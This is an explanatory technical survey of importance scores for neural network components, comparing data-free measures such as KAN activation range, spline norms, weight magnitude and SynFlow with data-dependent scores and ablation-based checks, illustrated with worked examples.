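# Data-Dependent and Data-Free Importance Scores for Neural Network Components

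## What an importance score is, and how it is checked

An importance score is a number that estimates how much a trained neural network depends on one of its parts. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a study of shrinking a small language model, defines the score as showing how much the network will degrade without that part. Some scores require running the network on example inputs and recording what happens inside it. Others use only the numbers stored in the network, so they take less computation and can be used when no data is available, but they include no direct information about how the network behaves on real inputs.

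A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. In the ordinary design, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a stored weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input, so it changes from input to input while the weights stay the same. A gradient is a rate of change. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the network's output by 0.03, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation is 3. Because a gradient is the slope at one point, it predicts the effects of small changes better than the effects of large ones.

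A component here is any part of a network that can be scored and removed on its own, such as a neuron or a weight row, the unit that *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses for language models. A weight row is one row of a layer's weight matrix and produces one number in that layer's output. Setting the row and its bias to zero makes that number zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

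### Why people rank components

The oldest reason to score components is pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. *LILA* (Behera, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA-2-7B, a mid-sized language model, takes about 14 gigabytes of graphics memory at half precision. Deleting whole neurons leaves smaller matrices that ordinary hardware can process quickly, and importance scores are used to choose which neurons to delete.

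Researchers who want to understand a network instead need to know which components to examine. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, search for circuits, small sets of components that are causally responsible for some behaviour. The language models in their main experiments have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each, too many to inspect by hand, so they use a score to select the top few per cent.

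The third use is to claim that particular components carry a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, and that editing them will change it. Eswar and colleagues point out that all three uses assume the score separates important components from unimportant ones, and that a failure can go unnoticed. For example, a badly pruned model can still reach its performance target after some repair. Pruning also requires the lowest-ranked components to be safe to remove, while a claim about a behaviour requires the highest-ranked ones to be those that carry it, and a score could do well at one end of the ranking and badly at the other.

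A data-free score is computed from the trained network alone, and much of its appeal is practical. Behera and colleagues note that example data may be unavailable where privacy matters, or may differ from the data the network will receive in use. They also argue that the weights already contain a complete description of what each neuron does. This is true in the sense that the weights determine a neuron's output for every possible input, but they don't determine which inputs will occur.

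### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

The distinction is easiest to examine in a network whose parts one can plot. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed one such network, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), in *KAN* (2024). It is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold's theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be written as a finite combination of one-variable functions and addition.

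In an MLP, each connection has a single numerical weight, and each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to the weighted sum of its inputs. In a KAN, each connection, or edge, has its own learned nonlinear function of one variable, and the nodes only add the results. With two inputs, an MLP neuron computes $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the fixed function, and a KAN node computes $\phi_1(x_1) + \phi_2(x_2)$, where both functions are learned.

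Each edge function has two parts:

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s\sum_i c_i B_i(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The SiLU term is a fixed smooth curve, close to zero for large negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The rest is a spline, defined on an interval of inputs that grid points divide into short stretches. Each $B_i$, called a B-spline, is a smooth bump made of polynomial pieces that is non-zero over only a few neighbouring stretches. The learned coefficients $c_i$ set the heights of the bumps, so changing one coefficient changes the curve only where its bump is non-zero. A grid of $G$ stretches with polynomials of degree $k$ gives $G + k$ bumps. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (Mysore, 2026), which uses KANs to forecast time series such as weather measurements, sets $G = 5$ and $k = 3$, so eight bump heights and a weight on the SiLU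 term fully describe an edge.

This makes one data-free score, the activation range $R$, very easy to compute. An edge function has one input and its grid covers a bounded interval, so $R$ is the curve's highest value on that interval minus its lowest. If the curve runs between −0.4 and 1.1, $R$ is 1.5. This method does not carry over to an MLP neuron, because the neuron's output depends on many inputs and its weights do not show how far each input varies. A single MLP connection does have a one-variable function, but that function is a straight line, so ranking connections by range over a common interval gives the same order as ranking them by absolute weight.

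Liu and colleagues adjust each edge's grid during training to fit the activations that arrive there, since those can drift out of the original interval. Once training ends, the grid is fixed and computing $R$ takes no data, but the training data may have influenced the interval over which $R is computed. Even a well-placed interval may have poor coverage, meaning that real inputs don't reach most of it. An edge's whole range could then come from a peak where inputs almost never fall.

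### Two questions that sort the scores

Importance scores differ in whether computing them requires data and whether they depend on what later layers do with the component's output. A score that ignores the later layers is a local score. All four combinations of these properties exist, so a score that uses data does not necessarily measure influence on the output, though people often assume it does.

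Activation range uses no data and is local. Liu and colleagues prune KANs with a score that uses data but is also local, the average absolute size of an edge's output over a set of inputs (its L1 size). *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up to the original KAN proposal, points out that an edge with large outputs may contribute nothing if the rest of the network is effectively a zero function.

A score can also use a gradient without using data, though this combination is less familiar. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) introduced one such score, SynFlow, in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. It multiplies the size of a weight by the combined strength of all the paths leading into it and out of it. They designed it for networks that have not yet been trained, but the calculation works on any set of weights. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*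 (2020) describes computing the score by replacing every weight with its absolute value, feeding in a list of ones instead of data, and taking a gradient.

The remaining combination is Mysore's data-weighted importance $I$ for KAN edges, which is the average, over data, of the absolute value of activation times downstream gradient.

| | Local: ignores later layers | Depends on later layers |
|---|---|---|
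| **No data** | Activation range $R$ of a KAN edge (Mysore) | SynFlow (Tanaka and colleagues) |
| **Uses data** | Average absolute output of a KAN edge (Liu and colleagues) | Data-weighted importance $I$ (Mysore) |

Two invented cases show why the table's columns matter as much as its rows. In the first, edge A's output ranges from −1 to 1 on real inputs and edge B's from −0.1 to 0.1, but the later layers multiply A's contribution by zero and B's by five. Both local scores in the table would rank A first, and collecting more data would not help, because the missing information is in the later layers. In the second, A and B feed the same node and have equally tall curves, but A's peak lies where no input ever falls. Knowing the later layers does not help in this case, and only data can separate the two edges.

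Common scores for language models can be classified the same way. Among those that Eswar and colleagues compare, the average size of the weights in a row belongs with activation range. The average size of a row's output belongs with the L1 score, as does Wanda, which multiplies weights by the typical size of their inputs. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path of inputs, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit for the output backwards through the layers. Both use data and depend on later layers.

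$R$ and $I$ therefore differ in how they treat both the data and the later layers. If their rankings disagree, the disagreement alone cannot show which difference caused it. The L1 score would help separate the two causes, since it differs from $I$ mainly in leaving out the later layers.

### The yardstick: removing the component

A score is an estimate, and the usual way to check it is to take the component out and measure the damage. Researchers call this ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe importance as the gap in performance between the full model and the model with the component ablated. They prefer this to relying on gradients, which are local slopes and can misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear network. For an edge $e$, Mysore writes the damage as

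$$\Delta_e = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f^{(-e)}(x), y\big) - \ell\big(f(x), y\big)\right],$$

where $f$ is the full network, $f^{(-e)}$ the network without the edge, $\ell$ the prediction error and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over test examples. A positive value means that the edge was helping.

"Without the edge" has to be defined, because the next layer still needs a number in place of the edge's output. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over data. The two can disagree. For example, an edge that always outputs 5 has an activation range of zero. Mean ablation replaces 5 with 5, which changes nothing, so the edge appears unimportant. Zero ablation makes the same edge appear important, because it shifts the node the edge feeds by 5 on every example and may ruin the prediction.

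Both answers are partly right, because the network relies on that 5 but the edge passes on no information about the input. Li and Subramani observe that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason it should be a neutral state for a component. The problem is worse in transformers, the design behind most language models, because every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later ones inputs unlike those they normally receive, and therefore treats zero ablation as the more aggressive method. The order can reverse in image classifiers, where *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports less damage from zeros than from means.

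According to Li and Janson, ablation can hurt performance because it deletes information that the component carried about the input, or because the replacement value inserts misleading information, which they call spoofing. They count only the deletion as importance. Their method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant replacement value that does the least damage, so the damage it measures can never exceed that of zero or mean ablation on the same data and error measure. It requires an optimisation for the components being removed. The choice of method does not always change the conclusion. When Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with means instead of zeros, the accuracy losses from removing circuits of large components correlated at 0.97 with the original losses, although this result concerns whole sets of components, not the ranking of individual ones.

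### The deletion test

Removing components one at a time can also mislead because, if two neurons do the same job, removing either may do almost no damage even when removing both does a lot. Many studies therefore remove components in groups. A deletion test ranks all the components by a score, removes the top $k$, and measures the damage. It then repeats the removal with $k$ random components and with the bottom $k$, starting from the intact network each time. Mysore counts a ranking as faithful if removing the top group does more damage than removing the random group, and removing the random group does more than removing the bottom group. Eswar and colleagues apply a version of the test to weight rows. They remove between 0 and 90 per cent of the rows from either end of the ranking and report the difference in damage between the two ends.

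The random group serves as a control because removing any component reduces the network's capacity somewhat. A careful control also resembles the group it is compared with. Li and Subramani match theirs in number and type of component, so that a set made mostly of large blocks does not look important merely because its blocks are large.

A standing objection to these tests is that deletion puts the network into states that did not occur in training, which may cause some of the measured damage. Eswar and colleagues reply that both arms of their test zero the same number of rows, so any general effect of unfamiliar states cancels when one arm's result is subtracted from the other's. This seems only partly right. Zeroing a component with large outputs moves the network further from its usual states than zeroing one with small outputs, so a score that tracks output size could benefit from this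 effect. Activation range is roughly such a score, so repeating the test with mean ablation is worth the modest effort.

### Comparing two rankings

Two measures describe how far two rankings agree. Spearman correlation compares the complete orders and runs from −1, when one order reverses the other, to 1, when they are identical. For $n$ components without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

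where $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s places in the two rankings. Suppose one score orders four edges A, B, C, D and another orders them B, A, C, D. Two edges have each moved by one place, the squared differences sum to 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

Jaccard overlap compares sets, usually the top $k$ items under each score. It is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the top three are A, B and C under one score and B, C and D under another, the sets share two of four items and the overlap is 0.5. The measures can give very different results for the same rankings. In the Spearman example, the top-one sets are {A} and {B}, with an overlap of 0, while the top-two sets are identical, with an overlap of 1.

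High agreement between two scores does not show that either is right, since both could be wrong in the same way. The damage from removal is a better reference, but measuring it individually for each component takes a separate run of the network, which adds up to a lot of compute with hundreds of thousands of neurons. A gradient-based score covers every component in a few passes over the data, and activation range needs no passes. The remaining question is when the rankings from these faster scores match the damage that removal causes.

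## Scores that need no data

The activation range of an edge $e$ is $R_e = M - m$, where $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest values that its function $\phi_e$ takes on the grid. Mysore describes this range as functional capacity, meaning how much the edge's output could vary, whether or not it ever does.

This example uses a grid from −1 to 1 with four intervals. The spline is piecewise linear rather than cubic to keep the arithmetic short. Each basis function is then a triangle with its tip at a grid point, so the spline's value at each grid point equals the coefficient there. The coefficients are 0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 0, and the weights are 1 on the spline and 0.5 on the SiLU term.

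| Input $z$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spline | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 × SiLU | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Edge output | −0.03 | 0.31 | −0.20 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The highest output is 0.76 and the lowest is −0.20, so $R = 0.96$. Both extremes fall on grid points here, but a cubic curve can also peak between grid points. In practice, one therefore evaluates the curve at, say, a hundred closely spaced inputs and takes the largest and smallest outputs.

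Adding 5 to every coefficient would raise the whole curve by 5 and leave $R$ at 0.96, because a constant offset cancels in the subtraction. $R$ would also stay at 0.96 if nearly all real inputs fell between −0.1 and 0.1, where this curve varies by only 0.19, or if the later layers discarded the edge's output.

### What a small range guarantees

Despite these gaps, $R$ limits how much damage one kind of removal can do. Replace the edge's output $\phi_e(z)$, where $z$ is its input, by a constant $c$ between $m$ and $M$. As long as the input stays inside the grid, the true output also lies between them, so it differs from $c$ by at most $M - m = R$. The receiving node only adds, so its value moves by the same amount. If $K$ is the most the network's output can change per unit change in that node, then

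$$|f^{(e\to c)}(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; K\,|\phi_e(z) - c| \;\le\; K R_e,$$

where $f^{(e\to c)}$ is the network with the constant in place. With $K = 2$, replacing the edge in the table moves the output by at most 1.92. $K$ has to hold at every value between the node's old and new positions, so a gradient measured at one point is not enough to supply it.

Mean ablation satisfies the condition on $c$, since an average of numbers between $m$ and $M$ also lies between them. Setting $c$ to the midpoint of the range halves the limit. If $R$ is zero, the edge is a constant, so one can add that constant to the node and delete the edge with no effect.

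Zero ablation has no such guarantee, because zero may lie outside the edge's range. Zeroing the edge that always outputs 5 moves its node by 5, although the width of its range is zero. An edge's offset can also change without changing what the network computes. Adding 5 to one edge into a node and subtracting 5 from another leaves the node's sum unchanged on every input. The widths of both ranges also stay the same, but zero ablation of either edge now has a different effect. This is another reason to check $R$ against mean ablation.

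A small $KR$ shows that an edge is safe to replace, but a large $KR$ doesn't show that replacing the edge would do harm. The limit therefore supports pruning the lowest-ranked edges but gives little information about the highest-ranked ones. In Mysore's forecasting networks, the edges with the largest ranges did matter, as a later section describes.

Comparing edges that feed different nodes takes more care, because $K$ varies between nodes. If we ignore the SiLU term, whose shape is fixed, we can multiply every curve into one node by ten and stretch the curves out of that node horizontally by ten to match. The network still computes the same function, but the ranges of the incoming curves are ten times larger and $K$ is a tenth of its old value.

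For $R$ to describe the curve, inputs must also stay inside the grid, because beyond it the bumps die away while the SiLU term continues. *KANELÉ* (Hoang, Gupta and Harris, 2026) converts trained KANs into lookup tables for FPGAs, which are chips whose logic the user can reconfigure. It clips the values passed between layers to a fixed interval, so no edge can receive an input outside its grid.

### Norms of the curve and of its coefficients

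Hoang and colleagues rank edges by a different summary of the curve, its norm over a sampled set of inputs $\mathcal X$:

$$\|s_e\|_2 = \Big(\sum_{x\in\mathcal X} s_e(x)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $s_e$ is the spline part of the edge function, without the SiLU term. The samples match the limited set of values that the chip can represent. Edges whose norm falls below a threshold are pruned during training, and the threshold rises gradually so that early pruning does not disturb learning. If a node has no remaining connections to the next layer, they prune its incoming edges too, which is the only point at which later layers enter the procedure.

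Unlike $R$, the norm depends on how wide a peak is and includes the curve's offset. Over 64 sampled inputs, a curve that equals 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere has a norm of 1, while a curve that equals 1 at half of the inputs and 0 elsewhere has a norm of 5.7, though both have $R = 1$. A spline that equals 5 everywhere has zero range, but its norm over eight sampled inputs is 14.1.

Including the offset is the right choice for their purpose. No single value in a list can exceed the list's norm, so zeroing a spline with norm 0.01 moves the node by at most 0.01 on any input the chip can represent. $R$ gives no such guarantee for zero ablation. The bound covers only the spline part and, like $R$, does not depend on how often each input occurs.

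Measuring a spline's coefficients takes even less computation than measuring its curve. Akazan and Mbingui (2025), in *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, do this to choose the most useful features (columns) of a data table. They score each feature by the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the spline coefficients on all the first-layer edges that leave it.

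They justify the L2 version with an inequality. For a single spline $g(z) = \sum_i c_iB_i(z)$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\|c\|_2^2 \;\le\; \mathbb E\big[g(z)^2\big] \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}\|c\|_2^2 .$$

The middle term is the spline's average squared output on data, which the paper calls energy. It equals the average squared change in the node's value when the spline is set to zero. The two constants are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $\mathbb E[B_i(z)B_j(z)]$, which depend on how often inputs land on each bump and on each overlapping pair.

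The right-hand side needs no data. B-splines are never negative and add up to 1 everywhere on the grid, so their squares add up to at most 1, and $\lambda_{\max}$ cannot exceed 1. Small coefficients therefore guarantee small energy. The left-hand side depends on how well the inputs cover the grid. If no input reaches one of the bumps, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, and that bump's coefficient adds to the norm but not to the energy, however large it is. Akazan and Mbingui assume standardised inputs and regularly spaced grid points, which keep the two constants reasonably close. Even so, if $\lambda_{\max}$ is nine times $\lambda_{\min}$, the inequality can rank two splines on the same input by energy only if one has at least three times the other's norm.

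Equal coefficients produce a flat line however large they are, so coefficient size does not indicate how curved a function is. A later section presents evidence for this. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is higher when a feature's effect is spread over many grid points. For example, the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an L2 norm of 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 2. This contradicts Akazan and Mbingui's statement that the L1 norm gives higher values to features whose effect is concentrated on a few grid points.

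The L1 and L2 norms sometimes gave very different results in experiments where other models were trained on the 60 per cent of features kept under each score. On a small diabetes dataset, gradient-boosted trees explained 42 per cent of the variance with all features, 42 per cent with the L2 selection and 24 per cent with the L1 selection. A score based on gradients over data gave 40 per cent, so using data brought no advantage over L2. On California house prices, using data helped ridge regression, a linear model, much more. It explained 59 per cent of the variance with the gradient selection, against 39 per cent for L2 and 31 per cent for L1. These results are indirect evidence about importance inside the KAN, because the experiments tested how well other models could use the chosen features.

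### Weight magnitude in ordinary networks

The standard data-free score for an MLP is the absolute value of a weight, or its average over a weight row. As *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) points out, it applies to any trained model without changing how the model was trained. It is also closer to activation range than it looks. A row computes $\sum_j w_jx_j + b$, and if each input can lie anywhere between $-B$ and $B$, the result has a range of exactly

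$$2B\sum_j |w_j|.$$

For rows of equal length, ranking by average absolute weight is therefore the same as ranking by range, and the bias $b$ cancels as an offset does. This calculation is weak because it assumes that the inputs can take any combination of values. A row with weights 1 and −1 has a calculated range of $4B$, but if its two inputs are always equal, it always outputs its bias.

Weight magnitudes can also change without affecting what a network computes. In a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive ones through unchanged, this happens when a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 100 and its outgoing weights are divided by 100. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) tested how such rescaling affects pruning in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. They trained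 ResNet-18, an image classifier, rescaled its channels by random factors of 1, 128 or 4,096, pruned the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. With 80 per cent of the weights pruned, accuracy reached 66.5 per cent without the rescaling and 15.8 per cent with it. With 20 per cent pruned, the rescaling made almost no difference.

Rescaling like this does not happen by accident, and ordinary training tends to even out the scales. Tanaka and colleagues show that in a simple fully connected network trained in very small steps, the sum of squared weights changes at the same rate in every layer. In an image classifier they trained, the average squared weight in each layer became closer to inversely proportional to the layer's size. Magnitude works as a score partly because training has this effect. A later section covers how well it works in language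 models.

### Synaptic flow

SynFlow, the method of Tanaka and colleagues, uses no data but does take later layers into account. It starts from a single number for the whole network,

$$F = \mathbf 1^{\!\top}\,|W^{[L]}|\cdots|W^{[2]}|\,|W^{[1]}|\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $|W^{[l]}|$ is layer $l$'s weight matrix with every entry made positive and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. Multiplied out, $F$ is a sum over all paths from an input to an output, and each path contributes the product of the absolute weights along it. The score of a weight is the weight times the gradient of $F$ with respect to it, which equals the part of $F$ that passes through that weight:

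$$S\big(w^{[l]}_{ij}\big)=\Big[\mathbf 1^{\!\top}\!\prod_{k>l}|W^{[k]}|\Big]_i\;\big|w^{[l]}_{ij}\big|\;\Big[\prod_{k<l}|W^{[k]}|\,\mathbf 1\Big]_j .$$

The first factor adds up the paths from the weight to the outputs, and the last adds up the paths from the inputs to the weight.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron A has incoming weights 1 and −2 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Neuron B has incoming weights 0.5 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of −4. A's incoming weight of −2 ranks above both weights into B by magnitude. Under SynFlow, it scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while each weight into B scores 0.5 × 4 = 2.

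With ReLU neurons, the first factor is a worst-case value of $K$, since it bounds how far the outputs can move per unit change in neuron $i$. SynFlow thus resembles $KR$, but is computed entirely from the weights. The same approach could give $K$ for a KAN if we find the steepest slope of each later edge function on its grid, multiply these slopes along each path and sum the products over all paths.

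Gonon and colleagues prove a guarantee for path-magnitude, a version of this score that also counts paths starting at biases. Zeroing any set of weights or biases changes a ReLU network's output by at most the sum of their scores multiplied by the larger of 1 and the largest absolute input value. In the example above, with inputs between −1 and 1, zeroing the −2 can change the output by at most 0.2. The result covers networks with pooling and skip connections but not attention, so it does not apply to transformers. In deep networks, the actual change can be far below the limit, because the limit includes paths through inactive neurons and adds the magnitudes of positive and negative paths that would otherwise cancel.

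In a network without biases, scores of this kind add up to the same total, $F$, in every layer, so weights in large layers have lower scores on average. Doing all the pruning in one step can then delete the largest layer entirely. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this by pruning in 100 rounds and recomputing the scores each time, so that a layer's remaining weights score higher as the layer shrinks.

Their experiments pruned networks before training. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) describes the basic limitation of that setting: the scores cannot account for how each weight's importance will change as the network learns. Pruning after training avoids this problem, but SynFlow has not done especially well on trained networks either. Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, applied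 it to trained image classifiers without retraining them afterwards. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it did consistently worse than plain magnitude. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, it behaved much like magnitude but always pruned the largest layers first, which helps only if those layers hold the most redundant weights.

Tan and colleagues also found that magnitude can be usefully combined with their own data-dependent score, which uses activations from a few example images and is slow to compute. On one CIFAR-10 network, they first pruned by magnitude until accuracy had dropped by 0.025, which removed 43.6 per cent of the parameters. Beyond that point, accuracy fell quickly if they continued with magnitude but held up if they switched to the data-dependent score. In this network, magnitude was enough to identify the clearly useless weights but not to rank the rest.

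### What the saving amounts to

Data-free scores usually take less computation than data-dependent ones, though the difference varies a lot. Gonon and colleagues measured how many milliseconds several scores took to compute for all the weights of a network on one graphics processor. One of these, loss sensitivity, is a data-dependent score that uses the curvature of the error to estimate how much removing each weight would increase the error.

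| Network | Forward pass, 1 image | Forward pass, 128 images | Magnitude | Path-magnitude | Loss sensitivity, 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.7 | 133 | 0.5 | 14 | 60 |
| VGG16 | 2.3 | 198 | 1.4 | 61 | 675 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.6 | 142 | 3.2 | 32 | 155 |

Path-magnitude takes more computation than running one image through the network, but much less than running 128. Computing the activation range $R$ means evaluating every edge at 100 points, which takes about as many function evaluations as running 100 examples through the KAN. This is far fewer than a pass over 50,000 examples needs.

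Data-free scores save too little time on small networks to matter, so anyone who has the data might as well use it. On a dataset of 53,940 diamonds, Akazan and Mbingui spent 528 seconds training the KAN, then 0.02 seconds computing the L2 coefficient score, 0.13 seconds computing the gradient score and 0.43 seconds removing each feature in turn. The case for data-free scores is stronger for large models. *GatePrune* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) scores whole attention layers of language models from the weights alone, and can prune a 13-billion-parameter model in 30 seconds on a CPU when the model does not fit in GPU memory. Saikumar and Varghese report removing up to 40 per cent of the attention layers with a loss of at most 1.5 percentage points in average accuracy.

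When someone has a trained network but no inputs that resemble the ones it will receive, for example because the training records are private and cannot leave a hospital, they need a data-free score unless they can generate synthetic inputs. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) removes 75 per cent of the parameters of three image classifiers, then uses synthetic data to train each pruned network to imitate its original, and recovers accuracy to within about one percentage point. Such data might also be good enough to compute a data-dependent score, but the score would reflect how the network behaves on synthetic inputs, which may differ from real ones in ways that matter.

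## Scores that use activations and gradients

The simplest score that uses data is the one in the original KAN pruning method, the average absolute output of an edge over $n$ example inputs:

$$|\phi_e|_1=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}|\phi_e(z_s)|,$$

where $z_s$ is the value that reaches the edge on example $s$. This is the edge's L1 norm on data, which is different from the L1 norm of its spline coefficients. For the edge worked through in the previous section, the norm is 0.33 if inputs land equally often on the five grid points and 0.20 if they all land on zero. The activation range is 0.96 in both cases.

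The L1 norm equals the average distance by which zero ablation moves the receiving node. It includes any constant offset in the edge's output, so adding 5 to the example curve raises the norm from 0.33 to 5.24. Subtracting the edge's mean output before taking absolute values gives the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance by which mean ablation moves the node. For this edge it is 0.29, with or without the offset.

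The original method uses the norm to prune whole nodes. It keeps a hidden node only if its largest incoming norm and its largest outgoing norm both exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. Checking the outgoing edges removes nodes that have little effect on the next layer. A node can still pass both checks even if the part of the network it feeds has no effect on the output two layers later.

### Passing scores back from the output

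*KAN 2.0* addresses this with an attribution score that starts at the output and works backwards. An edge's score is its receiving node's score multiplied by the edge's share of that node's spread, and a node's score is the sum over the edges that leave it:

$$B^{(l)}_{ij}=A^{(l)}_j\,\frac{E^{(l)}_{ij}}{N^{(l)}_j},\qquad A^{(l-1)}_i=\sum_j B^{(l)}_{ij},\qquad A^{(L)}_j=1.$$

Here the edge runs from node $i$ in layer $l-1$ to node $j$ in layer $l$, and $L$ is the output layer. $E$ is the standard deviation of the edge's output over the data, and $N$ is the standard deviation of the receiving node's sum. The indices in the formula printed in *KAN 2.0* don't match its definitions. In *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)*, a study that uses KANs to model how carbon moves through soil, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) inferred the intended recursion from intuition and the code.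 Their version measures spread by mean absolute deviation and starts from each output's variance instead of 1.

Suppose two hidden nodes, P and Q, feed one output. The edge from P to the output has a spread of 2, the edge from Q has a spread of 0.02, and the output's own spread is about 2, so P's score is 1 and Q's is 0.01. Suppose also that P has a single incoming edge with a spread of 0.5 and Q has one with a spread of 5. A local score is ten times higher for Q's edge. But each edge supplies all of its node's spread, so its attribution score equals the node's score, which is 1 for P's edge and 0.01 for Q's.

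Using the ratio also keeps the score unchanged under the rescaling that distorts activation range, because that rescaling multiplies $E$ and $N$ by the same factor.

*KAN 2.0* tests the score on two functions whose structure is known. For the first, $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2)$, many first-layer edges in the trained network were active but fed into inactive edges. These edges scored as important under the local norm, while the attribution score gave a much cleaner graph.

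The second function is $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, in which all four variables matter equally. The attribution score reflected this, but the local norm was wrongly higher for $x_3$ and $x_4$, probably because the network had learned the two halves at different internal scales, which the formula allows. These tests are convincing evidence of the fault in the local norm, but they cover only two small networks, shown as diagrams, and do not compare the scores with the damage from removal.

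An edge's share of the spread can also differ from its influence. Suppose a node adds edge A's output, which is 10 or −10, to edge B's, which is 1 or −1. If the next curve is 1 at sums of −9 and 11 and 0 at sums of −11 and 9, its output depends only on B, even though A's share of the node's spread is ten times larger. A curve this jagged is unlikely in a well-trained KAN, but the recursion cannot detect even milder versions of the problem.

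Fan and colleagues use the scores during training, with a penalty that pushes the network to concentrate importance on a few edges. Without the penalty, their network was much worse at recovering the true relationships, because it relied on inputs that were merely correlated with the right ones.

### Activation times gradient

A gradient measures directly how the output responds to an edge. Mysore defines data-weighted importance as

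$$I_e=\mathbb E_x\left[\left|\,a_e(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial a_e}\right|\right],$$

where $a_e(x)$ is the edge's output on input $x$ and $\hat y$ is the network's forecast.

To see what $I$ estimates, fix one input and let $F(a)$ be the network's output when the edge outputs $a$ and everything before it stays the same. Zero ablation changes the output from $F(a)$ to $F(0)$. If $F$ is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

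$$F(0)-F(a)=-a\,F'(a)+\tfrac12a^2F''(c)$$

for some $c$ between 0 and $a$. Dropping the last term leaves $-aF'(a)$, whose size is the quantity that $I$ averages. So $I$ is a first-order estimate of the average absolute change in output under zero ablation. For example, if an edge outputs 0.5 on one input, where the gradient is 3, and −0.2 on another, where it is 1, then $I$ is (1.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.85.

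The estimate is exact when $F$ is a straight line. This holds for every edge in the last layer of a plain KAN, because the output is the sum of those edges' outputs. For earlier edges, the error depends on how nonlinear the later layers are as the edge's output goes from $a$ to zero. Replacing $a$ with its difference from the edge's mean output gives the corresponding estimate for mean ablation. An edge that always outputs 5 can have a high $I$, but its mean-ablation score is zero.

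Mysore's forecasting network adds a KAN to a linear model and multiplies the KAN's contribution by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The gradient passes through the gate, so if the gate is nearly closed, every edge behind it has an $I$ close to zero, even though its activation range is the same as it would be with the gate open.

Even a perfect estimate of the output change would differ from the damage $\Delta_e$. An edge can change the forecast a lot without making it worse on average, and the absolute value in $I$ discards the direction of the change. Mysore also sums the gradients of all the forecast values before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects on different values can cancel.

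*GLASS* (2025), a method for skipping neurons in language models, avoids the first difference by expanding the prediction error instead of the output. It uses the result to rank neurons rather than to estimate total damage, because it removes many neurons at once. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) found that, in a network that predicts the energies of groups of atoms, first-order estimates became less accurate as more of the network was pruned but remained strongly correlated with the actual changes.

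### Overshoot and saturation

Because $I$ uses the slope at a single point, it can be far too high or far too low. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives two small examples. In the first, a unit $f(x)=x$ feeds $g(y)=\max(y-1,0)$. At an input of 1.01, the output is 0.01, so removing the unit can change the output by only 0.01. But the slope there is 1, so activation times gradient is 1.01. The estimate is too high because it assumes a slope of 1 all the way down to zero, but the function is flat between 0 and 1. The paper prints an input just below 1, where the gradient is zero, but the example only works with an input just above 1.

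Saturation causes the opposite failure. Suppose a unit computes $y=2x$ and the output is $\min(y,1)$ (the paper prints a maximum by mistake). At $x=1$, the activation is 2 and the output no longer rises with $y$, so the gradient is zero. The unit therefore scores zero, although setting its activation to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

| | Overshoot | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Later function | $\max(y-1,0)$ | $\min(y,1)$ |
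| Activation $y$ | 1.01 | 2 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 1.01 | 0 |
| Output change under zero ablation | 0.01 | 1 |

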